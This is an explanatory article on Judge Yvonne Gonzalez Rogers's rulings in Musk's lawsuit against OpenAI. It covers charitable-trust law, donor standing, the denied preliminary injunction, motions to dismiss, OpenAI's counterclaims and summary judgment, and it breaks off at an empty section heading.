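# Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers and her rulings in Musk v. OpenAI

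## The judge, the lawsuit and the law it turned on

Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers is chief judge of the United States District Court for the Northern District of California, the federal trial court for San Francisco, Oakland and Silicon Valley. She presided over *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of breaking a promise to remain a charity. Musk also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. His central claims failed on 18 May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late and Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding. Before that, she had spent more than a year on the harder questions of what an organisation that began as a charity owes its donors and whether any of them can sue it.

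Gonzalez Rogers worked as a litigator in San Francisco until 2003. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, a Republican, appointed her, a Democrat, to the state trial court in Alameda County in 2008. President Barack Obama nominated her to the federal bench in 2011, and the Senate confirmed her by 89 votes to 6. She became chief judge on 1 July 2026, six weeks after the Musk verdict. She had often heard cases involving large technology companies. In *Epic Games v. Apple*, a dispute over Apple's control of its App Store, she granted Epic emergency protection for software tools that other developers relied on. She refused it for Epic's own game *Fortnite* because Epic seemed to have caused the problem itself. When Musk asked her for a preliminary injunction (a court order that forbids conduct while a lawsuit is pending), she had last granted one in the Epic case, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2025),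 *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn't stopped*.

### From charity to company

The parties agree on most of the history, which Gonzalez Rogers set out in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (available on FindLaw). Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They wanted someone other than Google to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, and wanted the public to benefit from it.

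By 2017 the founders had concluded that donations would never cover the cost. They discussed creating a for-profit arm but quarrelled over it. In a post answering Musk's first lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) said he had demanded majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and had later proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. Musk's side stressed a September 2017 email in which he refused to keep funding OpenAI without a firm commitment to the nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". Musk left the board in February 2018.

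In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' earnings, and then moved its employees and nearly all of its intellectual property there. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in July 2019, $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023.

Accounts of the case differ on how much Musk gave. The $45 million figure goes back at least to a 2024 post in which OpenAI put his donations at "less than $45M". Musk's lawyer told the court in February 2025 that the sum was about $45 million, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported. A month later, before either side had gathered much evidence, Gonzalez Rogers wrote of an undisputed "$44+ million" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). By January 2026 she had payment records and put the total at about $38 million, including $5 million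 a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million in office rent, which Musk kept paying until September 2020, long after he had left the board.

Musk settled on the lower number. "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," he testified, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He had written in 2023 that he gave $100 million, and OpenAI had announced at its launch that he might eventually give as much as $1 billion. It is unclear what accounts for the six or seven million dollars between the early estimates and the final one. Musk also gave four Teslas, which went to OpenAI employees, but those were worth far less than the difference. The $38 million is the best-supported figure for cash. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) reported about $133.2 million in donations from all sources between 2016 and 2020, so Musk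 supplied somewhat more than a quarter.

### Two lawsuits

Musk sued OpenAI twice, and some accounts confuse the two cases. He filed the first in a California state court in San Francisco on 29 February 2024. Bloomberg's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission* reports that he traced his alarm about corporate control of AI to Google's purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind, and that he attacked the events of late 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who then returned with Microsoft's support. Musk withdrew the suit on 11 June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, so the state court never ruled on whether his claims were legally sound.

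Gonzalez Rogers was assigned Musk's second suit, which he filed in federal court on 5 August 2024 as case No. 4:24-cv-04722 and expanded on 14 November. The expanded complaint had 26 claims in 107 pages, up from 15 claims in 83 pages in August (Insurance Journal, 2024).

xAI, the AI company Musk had started in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, joined him as a plaintiff. So did Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member who had also worked for Musk and who sued on the nonprofit's behalf. The new defendants included Microsoft and Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who had sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time. Musk also named Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive who had attended OpenAI's board meetings as a non-voting observer, and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general.

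In the *Verified First Amended Complaint*, Musk and Zilis (2024) gave three reasons for expanding the lawsuit. They alleged that OpenAI's conversion into a business, which the August complaint had only predicted, was now under way, that OpenAI and Microsoft were extracting promises from investors not to fund rivals such as xAI, and that OpenAI's safety practices had got worse. The claims included breach of contract, fraud, antitrust violations and racketeering. The twentieth claim, breach of charitable trust, became central to the case.

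Bringing xAI into the suit allowed OpenAI to describe the whole case as a competitor's attempt to slow down the market leader. That description may be accurate without defeating the charitable-trust claim, since a donor with a selfish motive can still have a valid claim. But it influenced much of what followed, including the state's decision on whether to help Musk.

### When a gift becomes a trust

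At the February 2025 hearing, Gonzalez Rogers remarked that Musk's donation to OpenAI was "a lot of money" to hand over "on a handshake". Musk confirmed at trial that no contract governed the donation and said he had relied on the founding mission and the corporate charter, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). The court therefore had to determine from emails and conduct what kind of transfer it was.

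Suppose a donor gives a university hospital a million dollars. If she attaches no purpose, she has made an outright gift, and the hospital may spend it on anything its charter allows. If she gives the money for cancer research, she has probably created a charitable trust, which is property given for a stated public purpose that the holder has a legal duty to carry out with it. She is then the settlor, the person whose gift creates the trust. If her deed of gift requires the hospital to forfeit the money if it closes its cancer ward, she has made a conditional gift. If she and the hospital exchange promises, such as her payments for a professorship in her name, they have a contract, and she can sue if the hospital breaks it.

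Conditional gifts and charitable trusts have different remedies. A recipient who breaks the condition of a gift can lose the property. When a charitable trust is breached, the donor normally gets nothing back, because the property is still dedicated to its public purpose and the court's task is to restore it to that purpose. As Gonzalez Rogers noted in her March 2025 order, California courts tend to find a trust where the documents do not clearly provide for forfeiture. They look for an intention to create a trust, property to put in it, and a charitable purpose.

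Purpose was the difficult element. Both sides relied on the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, a summary of trust law from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars on whose council Gonzalez Rogers sits. Courts often follow Restatements but are not bound by them. Under this one, a gift to a charity for its general purposes creates no trust, while a gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research, does. Musk said he had attached two terms to his gifts, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it be open source, which means publishing its technology for anyone to use. OpenAI replied that these terms only repeated its public founding documents. It argued that every donor gives on the understanding that the charity will follow its charter, so Musk's theory would turn every general gift into a specific one.

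This is a serious objection, but it depends on a distinction that is hard to draw for an organisation like OpenAI. A donor to a hospital can choose to fund one of its many activities, whereas OpenAI's founders set it up to do essentially one thing, so a gift for its general purposes is hard to tell apart from a gift for that thing. Legal experts consulted by Fortune (2025) in March 2025 considered it an open question whether Musk's money had created a trust at all.

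OpenAI cited *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles*, a 1953 California Supreme Court decision under which all the assets of a purely charitable corporation are subject to a charitable trust because of its stated purposes. It did not argue that a charity may do as it likes with general donations. The disagreement was therefore more about who could enforce OpenAI's obligations than about whether it had any.

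### Who may enforce it

Standing is a person's right to bring a particular claim to court. It is hard to decide who has standing to enforce a charitable trust, because the beneficiary is the public and no member of the public has more at stake than another. The traditional rule leaves enforcement to the state attorney general. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court loosened that rule to let trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest" in the trust sue as well, but it still wanted to protect charities from harassment by litigious outsiders.

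Whether a settlor has such an interest is disputed. The second Restatement (1959) expressly excluded settlors, but the third, in a volume published in 2012, lets them sue. In *L.B. Research v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a California appeals court allowed a donor that had endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, to sue over the university's failure to meet the terms. OpenAI read the case narrowly, as one about a donor whose contract provided for the money to return to it, and cited later decisions that deny standing to settlors who keep no such right. Gonzalez Rogers pointed out in her January 2026 order that UCLA's failure would have sent the money to another medical school, not back to the donor. She accepted Musk's standing as a settlor. OpenAI can still argue from the later decisions, since no California Supreme Court ruling squarely adopts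 the 2012 rule.

Musk and Zilis had also tried the traditional route of asking Attorney General Bonta for "relator" status. A California attorney general who does not want to sue can grant this status to a private person, who may then sue in the state's name. Musk and Zilis made Bonta a defendant because he had not answered, and because California law requires the attorney general to be a party when private plaintiffs bring a self-dealing claim like theirs.

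Bonta's office refused in a letter dated 14 April 2025. Supervising deputy attorney general Caitlin Noble wrote that a relator should normally have no personal stake in the outcome, whereas "Musk seeks the charitable assets for his own use", according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). Two months earlier, a group of investors led by Musk had offered about $97 billion for OpenAI's assets. Musk's lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood the bid and that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if it kept its nonprofit structure, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). Harrison's *Musk may challenge California on any decision not to join suit* (2025) reported that his lawyers also told Gonzalez Rogers the refusal was "not yet final" and that they might challenge it in court.

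The refusal concerned Musk's suitability to represent the state. It did not clear OpenAI, whose restructuring still needed the attorney general's approval. In the lawsuit, Musk could therefore seek to enforce the trust only in his own right.

### How a federal judge can end or narrow a case

Gonzalez Rogers ruled on the charitable-trust claim several times, and her rulings can look inconsistent unless the reader knows what each stage of a lawsuit requires. A defendant usually begins with a motion to dismiss, a request to throw out a claim because it fails in law even if every fact alleged is true. The judge weighs no evidence at this stage, so the plaintiff needs only a coherent account of facts that would amount to a legal wrong.

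A preliminary injunction requires far more, because it gives the plaintiff some of what he wants before trial. He must show that he will probably win and that, without the injunction, he will suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. The judge also considers which side an injunction would hurt more and whether it would serve the public interest. A claim can fail this test and still deserve a trial, which is why Gonzalez Rogers could refuse to block OpenAI's restructuring and offer Musk an early trial in the same March 2025 order.

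Summary judgment is a decision without trial, made after the two sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses under oath. The judge may grant it only if no important fact is in real dispute. She reads the evidence in the light most favourable to the party resisting the motion and does not decide whom to believe. Musk could therefore survive summary judgment without persuading her that he was right.

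The US Constitution guarantees a jury in federal suits that resemble the old common-law actions for damages, but a judge decides claims that descend from the English courts of equity, such as those involving trusts. The judge may still seat an advisory jury, whose verdict she is free to adopt or reject. Gonzalez Rogers seated nine advisory jurors in Musk's case and adopted their verdict the day they gave it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict concerned the statute of limitations, the law that sets how long a person may wait before suing. For fraud, California allows three years from the time the plaintiff discovered the facts or should have discovered them. The date on which Musk should have known what OpenAI was doing could therefore decide a claim before anyone considered whether OpenAI had done wrong.

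## The March 2025 refusal to block OpenAI's restructuring

Musk asked for a preliminary injunction in late 2024, soon after he expanded his complaint. Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments in Oakland on 4 February 2025 and began by asking when the two sides would be ready for trial. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, protested that he had come to discuss the injunction. She answered that she did not grant injunctions "unless I know what the endgame is", according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025).

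Much of the hearing went badly for Musk. Toberoff argued that OpenAI was cutting its rivals off from a small pool of wealthy investors and that the harm would be irreparable. Gonzalez Rogers called this "a stretch" in a case of "billionaires versus billionaires". She asked how she could find a restraint on trade when xAI had raised $11 billion, and said it was not her job to stop competition, according to Entrepreneur's *Musk v Altman Judge Says It Is a 'Stretch'* (2025). She also said Musk's proposed order was so broad that it would "effectively have me running the business".

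Gonzalez Rogers was more receptive to the lawsuit itself. She said the state-law claims were probably plausible, but she was less sure of the antitrust claims. She expected to grant the motions to dismiss only in part and said, "Something is going to trial in this case."

At the hearing, Toberoff also asked why Altman had never denied under oath that he had forbidden investors to fund rivals. Gonzalez Rogers thought the question was fair and gave OpenAI until the end of the week to file a declaration, according to Courthouse News' *Federal judge expects Musk-OpenAI lawsuit will go to trial* (2025).

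### Two tests for an injunction

Her 16-page order of 4 March began with the four requirements for a preliminary injunction from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 US Supreme Court decision. A plaintiff must show likely success on the merits (the underlying claim), likely irreparable harm without the injunction, a balance of equities in the plaintiff's favour, and that the injunction is in the public interest.

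The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, also allows an injunction when a plaintiff cannot show that he will probably win but raises "serious questions going to the merits" and the balance of hardships tips sharply in his favour. He must also show that irreparable harm is likely and that the injunction is in the public interest. Gonzalez Rogers took this test from *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (Fletcher and Mosman, 2011), where the court described it as a sliding scale on which strength in one element can make up for weakness in another.

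### Investors, shared directors and self-dealing

Musk's motion contained four requests, and three of them failed without much discussion of OpenAI's duties as a charity.

Musk and xAI wanted to stop OpenAI and Microsoft from discouraging investment in rivals. They alleged a group boycott that breached section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. In a group boycott, competitors combine to deprive another firm of something it needs. Such a boycott can be illegal without proof that it affected the market, but the plaintiff must show a horizontal agreement, one between firms at the same level of the market. xAI's main evidence was three news articles, from the *Financial Times*, Reuters and the *Wall Street Journal*. Gonzalez Rogers called them "classic hearsay". A judge may consider hearsay at this stage, but she gave the articles little weight. xAI admitted that it could not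 produce a declaration from any investor. She disregarded other declarations that xAI had filed with its reply brief, too late for OpenAI to answer, and added that they would not have changed the result.

xAI also did not show that Microsoft had agreed to a boycott, and a large investment in OpenAI did not prove one. In the declaration Gonzalez Rogers had ordered, Altman denied telling investors in the October 2024 funding round that they could not back competitors. He said that certain investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in a competitor. His denial was self-interested, and nobody had yet cross-examined him on it. But xAI had the burden of proof, and Gonzalez Rogers expressly took no position on what had happened. As evidence of harm, xAI could point to only one investor's decision, and some of OpenAI's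 own investors had contributed to the $11 billion xAI raised.

The request about shared directors failed because Musk raised it too late. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, another antitrust statute, bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. Hoffman had left OpenAI's board in March 2023, and Templeton had given up her observer's seat in July 2024. Musk first raised the claim in November 2024. He relied on the rule that a defendant cannot end a lawsuit just by stopping the conduct at issue, since the defendant might start again. Gonzalez Rogers held that the rule applies only to claims that were live when the plaintiff filed them. Her decision left open whether the arrangement had been lawful. At the hearing, she had said that Templeton "actually should not be there", according to Ortutay and O'Brien.

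Musk and Zilis also asked her to stop OpenAI from doing business with any entity in which a defendant had a material financial interest. Microsoft was a defendant and had invested in OpenAI's for-profit arm, so the order, read literally, would have stopped the nonprofit from dealing with its own subsidiary. Gonzalez Rogers did not need to consider that problem because the two were not among those who can sue under California's self-dealing statute. It allows suits by the attorney general, the charity itself, its members, directors and officers, and anyone with relator status. Musk and Zilis were former members, neither was a director or officer, and Bonta had not yet answered their request to become relators.

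In the same order, she ruled on parts of the pending motions to dismiss. She dismissed the shared-directors and self-dealing claims entirely. She held that Musk personally had no standing to bring the boycott claim, because any injury was xAI's, but left xAI's claim in place. The order did not touch most of the complaint's 26 claims. *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* (Meyer, 2025) describes the suit as four claims, three of which she dismissed, but this confuses the claims with the four requests for an injunction.

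### The emails and the "toss-up"

The remaining request was for an order stopping Altman, Brockman and OpenAI from taking any step towards a for-profit conversion. Musk had no gift document, so he relied on emails.

In June 2015, Altman sent Musk a plan that included a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." In March 2016, Brockman described the organisation's altruistic aims, and Musk answered, "Sounds good." A month later, Musk wrote that the founders had created OpenAI so that no one company or person would control AI. When Zilis told him in August 2017 about a corporate structure proposed by Altman and Brockman, he asked her to encourage them to "go start a company". In September 2017, Musk demanded a firm commitment to the nonprofit, and Altman said he was still enthusiastic about it. Musk also submitted his angry posts on X from 2023 and 2024.

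Some of this evidence was weak. The posts came years after Musk's donations and could hardly show the terms on which he had made them. The passages Gonzalez Rogers quoted from two other emails, of December 2015 and February 2016, concern OpenAI's competitors and the need for talented staff and don't mention donations or corporate structure. Of the emails she quoted, only the September 2017 exchange expressly makes money depend on OpenAI staying a nonprofit. Musk had been donating for well over a year by then, so the exchange is better evidence about his later gifts, such as the office rent, than about his earlier ones. Even for the later gifts, Altman's reply may have promised very little. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a business-law professor at Delaware Law School, asked in Meyer's article whether it created a valid claim or was only an "illusory promise".

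Gonzalez Rogers found the emails "highly suggestive". She rejected OpenAI's claim that there was no evidence its founders had sought Musk's money on these terms. But she also cited an exhibit to Musk's own complaint as evidence that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She concluded that his likelihood of success was "a toss-up" and so did not meet the high burden for a preliminary injunction.

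OpenAI had also argued that Musk lacked standing to bring the charitable-trust claim. Gonzalez Rogers wrote in footnote 11 that because Musk had left OpenAI years earlier, any standing had to come from an interest in its assets. She accepted him as a settlor, citing the "modern trend" in the third Restatement and the California authorities that follow it. She limited this finding to the motion before her but denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss on that issue.

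The finding was open to question. Musk was a settlor only if his gifts had created a trust, which Gonzalez Rogers had just called a toss-up. She also did not explain how a donor with no right to get his money back has an interest in the charity's assets.

### What OpenAI owed if there was a trust

Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the other three *Winter* elements depended on the first. She discussed them anyway, and her main remarks on OpenAI's obligations are in that discussion.

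On the public interest, she looked at OpenAI's certificates of incorporation, which state that the corporation is "organized exclusively for charitable and/or educational purpose" and not for anyone's private gain. Its specific purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology meant to benefit the public. She wrote that if a trust existed, preventing its breach would serve the public interest, and that the public would benefit from an injunction to the extent that a conversion put these purposes at risk. The certificates were less helpful to Musk on open source, because they commit OpenAI only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which leaves its directors plenty of discretion.

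She treated the balance of equities in the same way. Altman and Brockman had made "foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. *If* a trust existed (her italics) and OpenAI was breaching it, the balance "would certainly tip towards plaintiffs". She saw "no inequity" in preserving OpenAI's corporate form for a while, provided the case moved quickly.

Gonzalez Rogers was less guarded about irreparable harm. Musk's side had complained that OpenAI raised tax-subsidised donations, used them to develop technology and then moved the technology into for-profit companies. She agreed that using "the public's money" to fund a nonprofit's conversion causes "significant and irreparable harm". She attached no explicit condition to this remark, but it falls under her general statement that the later elements depend on the first.

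It is also the weakest part of her reasoning. Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit-law specialist at UCLA, told 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod* (2025) that only the Internal Revenue Service could really object to a donor's tax deduction. A charity usually benefits more from its exemption from income tax, but Chan Loui said OpenAI had probably gained little from that because it had made little income and its for-profit subsidiary would owe tax on any commercial profits. Courts also usually call harm "irreparable" only when money cannot compensate for it, and lost tax is a sum of money. The difficulty of undoing a completed conversion, which Chan Loui also mentioned, would have been a better reason.

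The finding can be reconciled with what Gonzalez Rogers said at the hearing, because her doubts there were about whether xAI would suffer as a competitor, and the harm she described in the order was to the public. On 10 February, six days after the hearing, Musk's group sent a letter bidding $97.375 billion for OpenAI's assets. OpenAI asked to put the letter in evidence, arguing that Musk could not consistently oppose every transfer of the assets except one to himself. His lawyers called the letter "entirely irrelevant". In footnote 10, Gonzalez Rogers admitted it and said she did not need to consider it, since Musk had already failed to meet his burden, but added that it "does undermine the claim of irreparable harm".

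### Could a toss-up have been enough?

An even chance of winning falls just short of the likelihood that *Winter* requires. The alternative "serious questions" test is easier to meet. The Ninth Circuit (1990), quoting an earlier case in an unpublished decision, wrote that serious questions need not even "present a probability of success" as long as the plaintiff has a fair chance. LexisNexis' *Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Preliminary Injunction Standards Chart (9th Cir.)* describes them as questions that a court cannot resolve at the injunction hearing. A toss-up fits both descriptions. Courts also used the test regularly. The Ninth Circuit's *Flathead-Lolo-Bitterroot v. State of MT* (2024) upheld a judge who had required only a serious question in an endangered-species case, and the Ninth Circuit (2026) restated both tests a year after the Musk order.

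In *Wild Rockies*, a judge in Montana refused to stop the US Forest Service from allowing logging on 1,652 acres of burnt forest because he found that the environmental group that sued was unlikely to win. The appeals court reversed his decision because he had not applied the serious-questions test. Mosman, a trial judge sitting with the panel, added that there is often no legitimate way to say so early in a case who will probably win.

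Gonzalez Rogers, unlike the Montana judge, quoted the test. Once she had found the merits evenly balanced, the test required her to decide whether the hardships tipped *sharply* towards Musk. She did not say whether they did, and concluded directly from the toss-up that he had not shown a sufficient likelihood of success.

Her conditional findings supply part of the missing step. In the Montana case, the group's members would lose the use of the forest whether or not the Forest Service had broken the law. But if Musk's gifts had created no trust, a conversion would deprive him of nothing he had a right to. His hardship was therefore as uncertain as his claim, which makes it hard to say that the balance of hardships tipped sharply in his favor.

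This does not fully answer the objection. The alternative test exists for cases in which the merits are in doubt, and it allows a judge to compare the harm each possible error would cause. Wrongly refusing an injunction might let through an unlawful conversion that no court could easily undo, while wrongly granting one might delay a lawful conversion by some months. If doubt about the trust counts against both Musk's claim and his hardship, the test is of little use to any plaintiff whose injury depends on a disputed right. Gonzalez Rogers seems to have thought a short delay acceptable. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that OpenAI had told her the injunction would "debilitate" its business, but she made no finding about that.

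She might well have refused the injunction anyway, because "sharply" sets a high standard, Musk's bid had weakened his claim of harm, and an early trial might settle the matter before OpenAI finished restructuring. Still, the order would have been stronger if she had explicitly applied the second test. Toberoff publicly welcomed the early trial, according to *Federal judge denies Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025).

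### Did Musk lose?

According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the court had found that Musk had no viable path to success. But the judge had called one of his claims a toss-up, so OpenAI's description cannot be right for that claim.

Several other commentators thought that Musk had gained more than he lost. Joseph Grundfest, an emeritus law professor at Stanford, told Local News Matters that the judge saw "potential merit" in the claim but needed more evidence. The same article pointed out that an early trial would give Musk earlier access to OpenAI's internal documents and its executives' sworn testimony. In Garrison Lovely's *What the headlines miss about the latest decision in the Musk vs. OpenAI lawsuit* (2025), Michael Dorff, a business-law specialist at UCLA, called the order "a big win for Musk" because a pending trial would make it harder for OpenAI to restructure quickly.

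Garrison Lovely went further and wrote that Gonzalez Rogers had found Musk's standing uncertain but had essentially said that an injunction would be justified if he clearly had standing. On this reading, she was inviting the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose standing nobody doubts, to step in. Chan Loui also thought it plausible that she was signalling to them.

The text supports a more cautious reading. Gonzalez Rogers accepted Musk's standing in footnote 11, and the toss-up was over whether his gifts had created a trust or contract at all. She assumed that they had in all her favourable remarks on the equities and the public interest. Her discussion of the public interest doesn't imply a hidden motive, since the public interest is one of the four *Winter* elements. She mentioned only the California attorney general's power to challenge the conversion, mainly when explaining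 who could sue for self-dealing, although Garrison Lovely wrote that she had repeatedly emphasised the power of the attorneys general.

Still, the view that the real doubt was about Musk has some merit. Chan Loui argued that OpenAI's assets were charitable whatever his emails showed, because OpenAI had committed them to the public when it was founded. If so, the public's interest in them did not depend on whether Musk had created a trust, and his emails mattered only to whether he was the right person to bring the suit. Gonzalez Rogers relied on the certificates of incorporation to describe OpenAI's purposes, but she did not consider whether they created enforceable duties apart from Musk's gifts. An attorney general could therefore take some encouragement from the order, though Gonzalez Rogers had not said that the conversion was unlawful.

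Her offer of an early trial is better evidence of her concern than her conditional statements are. At the hearing, she had indicated that a trial was unlikely before June 2026, and she now thought the whole case would not be ready until 2027 or 2028. Citing the "potential for harm if a conversion contrary to law occurred", she offered to try the conversion claim alone in the autumn of 2025, possibly with the related contract claims, and to put everything else on hold. OpenAI could continue restructuring in the meantime. She gave the parties until 14 March to respond.

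## Rulings that shaped the trial, March 2025 to April 2026

The autumn trial that Gonzalez Rogers had offered never took place. On 4 April 2025 she split the lawsuit into core claims, which would go to an early trial, and stayed claims, which would wait until that trial was over. The core claims were the charitable-trust claim and the related contract and fraud claims, and the stayed claims were mostly antitrust claims. The two sides had proposed different lists of core claims, and she adopted OpenAI's (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*).

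The new trial date was in spring 2026, and it moved more than once. In August 2025, PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI's Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed* gave it as 16 March, while Belanger (2025), in *Sam Altman finally stood up to Elon Musk after years of X trolling*, gave 30 March. The date was still 30 March at a hearing on 7 January 2026, but eight days later Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported a date in late April. The final date was 27 April. A trial in autumn 2025 was probably not feasible because the parties were still gathering evidence and expert testimony through December. It is unclear why the date later moved from March to April.

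### The May 2025 dismissals

On 1 May 2025, Gonzalez Rogers ruled on the motions to dismiss the core claims. Both sides agreed that no single document was a contract, and she rejected Musk's argument that emails from 2015 to 2019 together formed an express contract. She let him argue instead that the parties' conduct had created an implied one. She also allowed his claim for unjust enrichment to proceed, which lets a plaintiff recover a benefit that a defendant has unfairly kept at the plaintiff's expense.

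The fraud claim survived because Musk alleged that the defendants got his money by promising a nonprofit while intending to build a business that would enrich them. The constructive fraud claim, which requires a breach of a duty of trust but no intent to deceive, also survived. OpenAI argued that Musk had sued too late, because Altman had emailed him about the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the email concerned the subsidiary and not OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit at the centre of the alleged promises. The distinction is weak, since moving the nonprofit's work into a subsidiary was much of what Musk complained about. But at this stage she had to decide only whether the complaint itself showed that he had sued too late.

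Several other claims fell:

- **False advertising under California law.** Musk had agreed to fund OpenAI in June 2015, six months before the public statements that supposedly misled him, and he had helped to write those statements.
- **Breach of fiduciary duty to OpenAI.** Musk and Zilis brought this claim on the nonprofit's behalf, and she had already held in March that they had no standing to do so.
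- **Aiding and abetting fraud.** The alleged promises ended in early 2019, and Microsoft did nothing to assist a for-profit transition until that July. It could not have helped with a fraud that was already complete.
- **Racketeering.** Developing technology and setting up subsidiaries are not the kinds of crime that the racketeering statute covers.

Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's federal false-advertising claim but not xAI's, which was stayed along with other claims. She also rejected a brief from former OpenAI employees because it offered facts rather than help with the legal questions.

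Musk had permission to rewrite his racketeering claims and a claim that OpenAI had breached an implied duty of good faith. On 12 August 2025, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the new versions "without leave to amend", as The American Bazaar quoted.

### OpenAI's counterclaims

Meanwhile, OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims on 9 April 2025, accusing Musk and xAI of a harassment campaign including hostile posts on X, a pretextual demand for corporate records, the withdrawn state lawsuit and private efforts to stop investors from backing Stargate, its data-centre venture with Oracle and SoftBank. Most of the legal argument concerned the February 2025 offer of $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which OpenAI called a "sham bid". According to OpenAI, the offer letter contained no evidence of financing, and none of the investors had studied the business. One of them, Ron Baron, said on television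 that he had committed $5 million, and suggested that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. OpenAI traced the price to a joke about 974 Praf, a character in an Iain Banks novel.

OpenAI's first claim was under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It argued that Musk's bid was unfair because he meant it to hamper a competitor's fundraising, and fraudulent because it misled the public about his intentions. The bid was the wrongful act alleged in this claim, and OpenAI cited the rest of his campaign mainly as a reason to expect similar conduct unless the court intervened. The losses it listed were advisers' fees and employees' time. The second claim was for interference with OpenAI's relationships with investors, employees and customers.

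Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss or delay the counterclaims, according to Arab News' *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*. One issue was the litigation privilege, a California rule that protects statements made in connection with a lawsuit. On 12 August, she held that promoting the bid in the media was too far removed from courtroom advocacy for the privilege to apply, according to Mealey's' *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025). Belanger quotes her as finding it enough, at that stage, for OpenAI to allege that the bid was "a sham and designed to mislead".

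She was impatient with both sides and said their "gamesmanship" was "obvious, as each flip flops". In February, OpenAI had used Musk's bid letter to show that he wanted the assets for himself, but by April it was arguing that he had never meant to buy them.

Gonzalez Rogers put off the counterclaims against Musk, as he had wanted, because the events behind them came after those behind his contract claim. In a footnote to her January 2026 order, available on FindLaw, she listed the counterclaims among the stayed claims, although PYMNTS implied that a jury would hear both sides' claims in March 2026. Musk was still answering the counterclaims in August 2026, according to MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026).

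### The restructuring goes ahead

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, which can earn profits for shareholders but must also consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept control and received about 26 percent of the company, and Microsoft received about 27 percent. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) notes that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had negotiated with OpenAI over the plan and that neither objected.

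Gonzalez Rogers could no longer prevent the conversion. If Musk won, she would have to decide whether to undo it at the expense of investors who now held shares. An early trial in autumn 2025 might have avoided that problem. But Musk also complained of the 2019 subsidiary and the Microsoft investments that followed, so his case did not depend on the October transaction alone.

### Summary judgment: did Musk's gifts have a specific purpose?

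Before the restructuring closed, OpenAI and Microsoft asked for summary judgment. Musk had just given up his implied-contract claim because Gonzalez Rogers made him choose between it and unjust enrichment. That left four claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. At the January hearing, she said a jury must decide whether Altman had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). On 15 January 2026, she sent all four claims to trial.

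In its motion, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had made general gifts, which create no trust. Its tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted donations, and Musk, who had access to the filings, had not objected. Gonzalez Rogers answered that a donor need not add conditions beyond the charity's existing mission. For example, a gift to a research hospital for medical research creates a trust even if the hospital already does that research. If Musk had given on the terms that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source, those terms were specific enough to create a trust. The evidence she cited for them at this point was Musk's deposition, and she left a jury to decide whether he had attached them.

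The hospital comparison is imperfect because a donor who specifies "medical research" restricts how the hospital spends the money, whereas one who specifies "stay a nonprofit" restricts what the recipient may become. Gonzalez Rogers also did not discuss the tax filings. They were not conclusive, since OpenAI had prepared them, but a jury might well have counted them against Musk.

### Donations through intermediaries

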